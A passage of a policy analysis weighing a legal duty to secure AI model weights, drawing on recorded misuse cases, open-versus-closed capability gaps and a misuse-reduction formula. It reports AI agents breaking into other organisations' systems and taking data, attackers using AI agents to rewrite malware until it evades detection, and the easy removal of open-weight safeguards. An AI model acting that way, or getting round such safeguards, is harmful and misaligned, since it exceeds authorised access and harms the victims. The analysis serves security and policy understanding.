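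The commerce ministry had made a similar argument after earlier American claims about Kimi K3. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry denied the distillation but also defended the practice as widespread in both countries. The two governments seem to disagree partly about what happened and partly about whether breaking a company's terms of use is theft.

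A duty to secure weights would not affect distillation, because distillation uses answers that the developer's service normally gives customers. The agencies instead advise developers to look for suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share information with one another. Several of the accused companies publish their models' weights, so anyone who downloads them can get abilities that the companies obtained by distillation. Distillation may also help explain why nobody has confirmed a theft of frontier weights, because a competitor that can cheaply learn much of what it wants from a model's answers has less reason to risk stealing the weights.

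### What a custodial duty would have changed

The table below assumes a duty broader than any current law, covering everyone who holds unpublished weights, including customers and cloud hosts. Five of the nine cases involved recipients, insiders or use of the service: two leaks by people who had the weights legitimately, one case that came through a contractor's access, one theft by an employee, and one case of distillation. Outsiders broke in three times, and OpenAI's own agents were responsible for the remaining case.

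Only four of the recorded cases involved weights, and none happened at a leading developer's own data centre. Two began with approved recipients of the weights and two with break-ins at smaller companies. Most current duties apply only to the largest developers. Such a duty would have done little about three of the four cases, and would have prevented the fourth, the LLaMA leak, only if it had restricted who could receive a copy.

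| Case | Who held the material | Would the duty have applied? | Would compliance have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image model, 2022 | The developer | Yes | Possibly, depending on how the hackers got in |
| Google's chip and software secrets, 2022–2023 | Google | No, they were not weights | Only if limits on copying weights also covered other files |
| OpenAI's staff forum, 2023 | OpenAI | No, it held no weights | Only if the company had secured the forum to the same standard |
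| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Meta and approved researchers | Yes | Only if the duty had limited who could receive a copy |
| Mistral's older model, 2024 | A customer | Yes | Possibly, if few of the customer's staff could copy the file |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Anthropic, with access through a contractor | No, the users did not get the weights | No, unless the duty also covered access to the service |
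| Break-in by OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Hugging Face, a Modal customer and OpenAI | Only to any weights within the agents' reach | Probably not; it would have protected weights, not the data the agents took |
| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | A deployer and its cloud host | Yes, for the unfinished models | Possibly, if both companies had complied |
| Distillation, since late 2024 | American developers | No | No |

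## Evidence on how AI is actually misused

Most of what the public knows about AI misuse comes from the companies that sell access to models. In the cases they describe, misusers usually reached the model through the company's own service, using their own account or a stolen key. No public case appears to involve an attack with stolen frontier weights.

### Accounts and stolen keys

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. People used 560 of the accounts (67.3 per cent) to prepare an attack, for example by writing malware, and only 54 (6.5 per cent) to move around inside a network they had already broken into. Anthropic rated 33 per cent of the attackers as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56 per cent in the second six.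 Attackers may have become more dangerous, or the company may have become better at spotting dangerous ones.

The least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. Someone with little skill can evidently get a wide range of help from an ordinary account, so they have no obvious need for stolen weights.

Groups that work for governments use accounts too. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group with apparent links to the Russian state targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and rewrote the malware until it went undetected. *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026) describes an Iran-linked operation that used Claude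 to help target US naval forces. Such groups might be able to steal weights, but they did not need to for these operations.

Other attackers used stolen API keys. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use a model at the key owner's expense. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole several keys and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. One of the criminals had downloaded 1.8 million Android apps to search for passwords and keys left in the code. A developer can cancel a stolen key once somebody notices the misuse.

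Only one case of misuse in the September report, a case of distillation, involved Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes. Anthropic says that safeguards greatly reduce what Mythos will do for an attacker. If so, a capable group that wants the blocked abilities has more reason to steal the weights, and securing them becomes more important as a service's safeguards improve.

### What companies cannot see

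A company can monitor its own customers, but it learns almost nothing about people who run a model on private machines. Suppose 100 people misuse AI, 60 through company accounts and 40 with downloaded models. If companies catch half of the first group and investigators trace one person in the second, accounts will make up 30 of the 31 cases on public record, or 97 per cent, although their true share of misuse is 60 per cent.

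The published cases are also a selected sample. Anthropic's 832 accounts are the banned ones it knew enough about to analyse, and it describes the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel, saying they "aren't typical misuse". The company also has a commercial interest in showing that it catches misusers. Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or severe AI-assisted fraud, blackmail and similar crimes were, although the crimes were well documented.

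| Route | Public evidence | Who might notice | Can anyone cut the misuser off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An account on a closed service | 832 banned accounts in one analysis | The developer | Yes, by closing the account |
| A stolen key | Several thefts; one key used for about three weeks | The developer or the key's owner | Yes, by cancelling the key |
| An open-weight model | Mostly researchers' tests | Almost nobody, if it runs privately | No |
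| Stolen weights | A stolen image model in 2022; no known attack with a frontier model | Almost nobody, if it runs privately | No |

The record is good evidence that accounts and stolen keys are enough for many criminals and some state groups. Misuse of stolen weights would seldom appear in the record, so it is poor evidence that such misuse is rare.

### Open-weight models and their safeguards

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can often easily undo its refusal training, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

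The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that a model's safeguards can sometimes be removed in minutes. In one example, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model whose safeguards had been removed how to make a dangerous virus, and the model answered. This shows that the safeguards were gone, but it doesn't establish that the answer was correct.

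Open models are also cheap. AISI paid about $85 for each attempt at a simulated attack on a company network with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It estimates that an attempt costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. A criminal who can't get what he wants from a closed service will usually find it easier to download one of these open models than to steal a developer's weights.

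### How far open models trail

Stolen weights give a thief an advantage only while the model is better than any that people can download. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that a closed model had reached the same score on general benchmarks 93 days before that date. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by one day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model.

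The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 comparison by the research group Epoch AI, Barry put the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They caution that some scores come from only a few tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after this comparison, so the gap may have narrowed.

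Estimates of how far open models lag depend heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that compared results on 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so private tests may better indicate what someone misusing a model could do. Epoch AI reported in May that the gap on its general index had averaged four months since January.

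| Source | Ability tested | Open model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General | Best available | 4 on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

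These figures are measured from the day a closed model became available to customers, but a thief could steal it earlier. Suppose a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open model matches it six months after release. Someone who steals the weights as soon as training ends would be nine months ahead of users of open models, but that lead shrinks to three months if the theft happens three months after release.

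### Whether a short lead makes custody pointless

A critic could argue that a legal duty to secure model weights only delays the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months, and that society can cope without the delay. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, comes close to this view. Anthropic had presented Claude Mythos Preview in April as a serious danger in the wrong hands. Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had since reached the same level, and that little had visibly changed more than a month after anyone could download it. He wrote that if the Mythos weights had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with attacks coming sooner but no different in kind.

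Open models also help defenders. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the break-in by OpenAI's agents. On this view, a legal duty to secure weights would cost companies money and take up research time, would not address misuse through accounts or open models, and would protect an advantage that will soon disappear.

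Lambert's test is less conclusive than it sounds. The open model, GLM-5.3, may not have fully caught up, since Epoch AI gave it a score of 160 and Mythos Preview 165. A month is also a short time for harm to become visible. By 30 October, after a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, Lambert largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, warn against treating the absence of a catastrophe from open models as evidence of safety. That absence is surely some evidence that the models already published are safe, but very little evidence that stronger ones would be.

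A gap of a few months can matter a great deal if defenders use it. AISI calls this gap preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get the same abilities without the safeguards. Stealing the weights of those models would shorten that time.

However, a fix protects people only once they have installed it. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. The attacks worked on six versions and cost roughly $1,000 each. Firefox has more than 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hospitals and other organisations that are slow to update their software may gain little from a six-month lead.

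Each new model also renews the developer's lead. A spy with lasting access to the developer's systems could take each model as it appeared and would never fall behind. Keeping that spy out preserves the gap for as long as the developer stays ahead, even though each model loses its advantage within months.

Some dangerous models may never have an open equivalent. A model never offered to the public is hard to distil, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached a given score with private models before releasing anything. Developers of open models might also withhold the most dangerous ones, or governments might ban their publication. MacCarthy favours banning models that fail a safety assessment. He compares the objection that only criminals would then have them to the slogan "If guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns", and replies that most people get open models through platforms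 and cloud companies that US law can reach. A ban would probably deter casual misusers more than determined ones, since people can also share weights privately.

The critic seems largely right about ordinary cybercrime, where open models and accounts already give attackers most of what they need. The argument is much weaker for abilities that no open model has, or that defenders could not prepare for in six months.

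### The formula applied to model weights

The formula for the proportional fall in misuse, *s* × *c* × *k* × (1 − *r*), gives very different results for everyday and catastrophic misuse. Everyday misuse means fraud, malware and similar crimes. Catastrophic misuse means a rare attack by a capable group or state that could kill many people or disable essential services. For catastrophic misuse, *s* is a share of expected harm, not of the number of incidents. There are no data to calculate these factors, so the ranges below are judgements.

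| Factor | Everyday misuse: range (middle) | Catastrophic misuse: range (middle) |
|---|---|---|
| *s*, the share that depends on unauthorised access to a holder's copy | 0.01–2% (0.2%) | 5–60% (25%) |
| *c*, the share of holders that comply because of the duty | 10–60% (30%) | 10–90% (40%) |
| *k*, the share of that misuse which compliance stops | 20–90% (50%) | 5–70% (30%) |
| *r*, the share of blocked misusers who find a substitute | 80–99% (95%) | 10–90% (50%) |

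For everyday misuse, *s* is very small because criminals can use accounts, stolen keys or open models, but it is above zero because hobbyists used NovelAI's stolen image model. Most blocked thieves would find a substitute, so *r* is high. The range for *k* starts low because a single successful thief could publish the weights for everyone.

The value of *s* for catastrophic misuse depends on whether an attacker needs a model that is better than the open ones and free of the service's safeguards. Theft is one of the few ways to get such a model, but a capable group might also deceive the service, train its own model or manage without AI, so the range for *s* is wide. The low end of the range for *k* assumes a duty to reach SL3, which is not meant to stop intelligence agencies, and the high end assumes a duty to reach SL4 that works as intended.

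A case from biology shows how uncertain *s* and *r* are. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's systems stopped someone who wanted help with a grant application for research that would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The applicant may well have been an ordinary scientist. They could also have turned to an open model next, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biological questions than the American models it tested.

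Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Open models lag by less than a year, so they may already have reached that level. If so, a duty to secure weights can't prevent access to that level of help, though it may still limit access to any greater capabilities of the newest models.

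| Case | Everyday misuse prevented | Catastrophic misuse prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Every factor unfavourable | 0.000002% | 0.0025% |
| Middle values | 0.0015% | 1.5% |
| Every factor favourable | 0.2% | 34% |

With the middle values, the duty prevents 1,000 times as large a share of catastrophic misuse as of everyday misuse. Most of the difference comes from *s*, which is 125 times as large for catastrophic misuse, and a further factor of ten comes from the smaller chance of finding a substitute. Whether a misuser needs stolen weights is therefore the most important input in this comparison. Even if every holder complied and every theft failed, the duty could prevent at most 2 per cent of everyday misuse within these ranges.

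The duty prevents a smaller percentage of everyday misuse than of catastrophic harm. With the middle values, preventing everyday misuse would be worth more only if everyday misuse cost over 1,000 times as much as the expected catastrophe. As an invented example, suppose that everyday misuse costs $10 billion a year, and that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $1 billion a year. The duty would then save $150,000 a year in everyday misuse and $15 million a year in expected catastrophic harm.

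For catastrophic misuse alone, *k* has the widest range relative to its size. Legislators can also influence it more directly than most other factors, by choosing the security level. Suppose *s* is 25 per cent and *r* is 50 per cent. A duty to reach SL3 might have a *c* of only 20 per cent, because the leading developers are already close to that level, and a *k* of 10 per cent against a state. That duty would prevent 0.25 per cent of the expected harm. A well-enforced duty to reach SL4 might have a *c* of 90 per cent and a *k* of 50 per cent, and would prevent 5.6 per cent, more than 20 times as much.

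*r* depends on how defenders use the extra time. An attacker who fails to steal a model may wait for an equally capable open one. Suppose 80 per cent of blocked attackers wait and the rest give up. If nobody has improved the defences by then, every delayed attack can still succeed, so *r* is 80 per cent and the duty prevents a fifth of the attacks it blocks. If better defences stop half of the delayed attacks, *r* falls to 40 per cent and the duty prevents three fifths. Six months may be long enough to fix a browser flaw, but it is usually too short to develop, test and distribute a vaccine.
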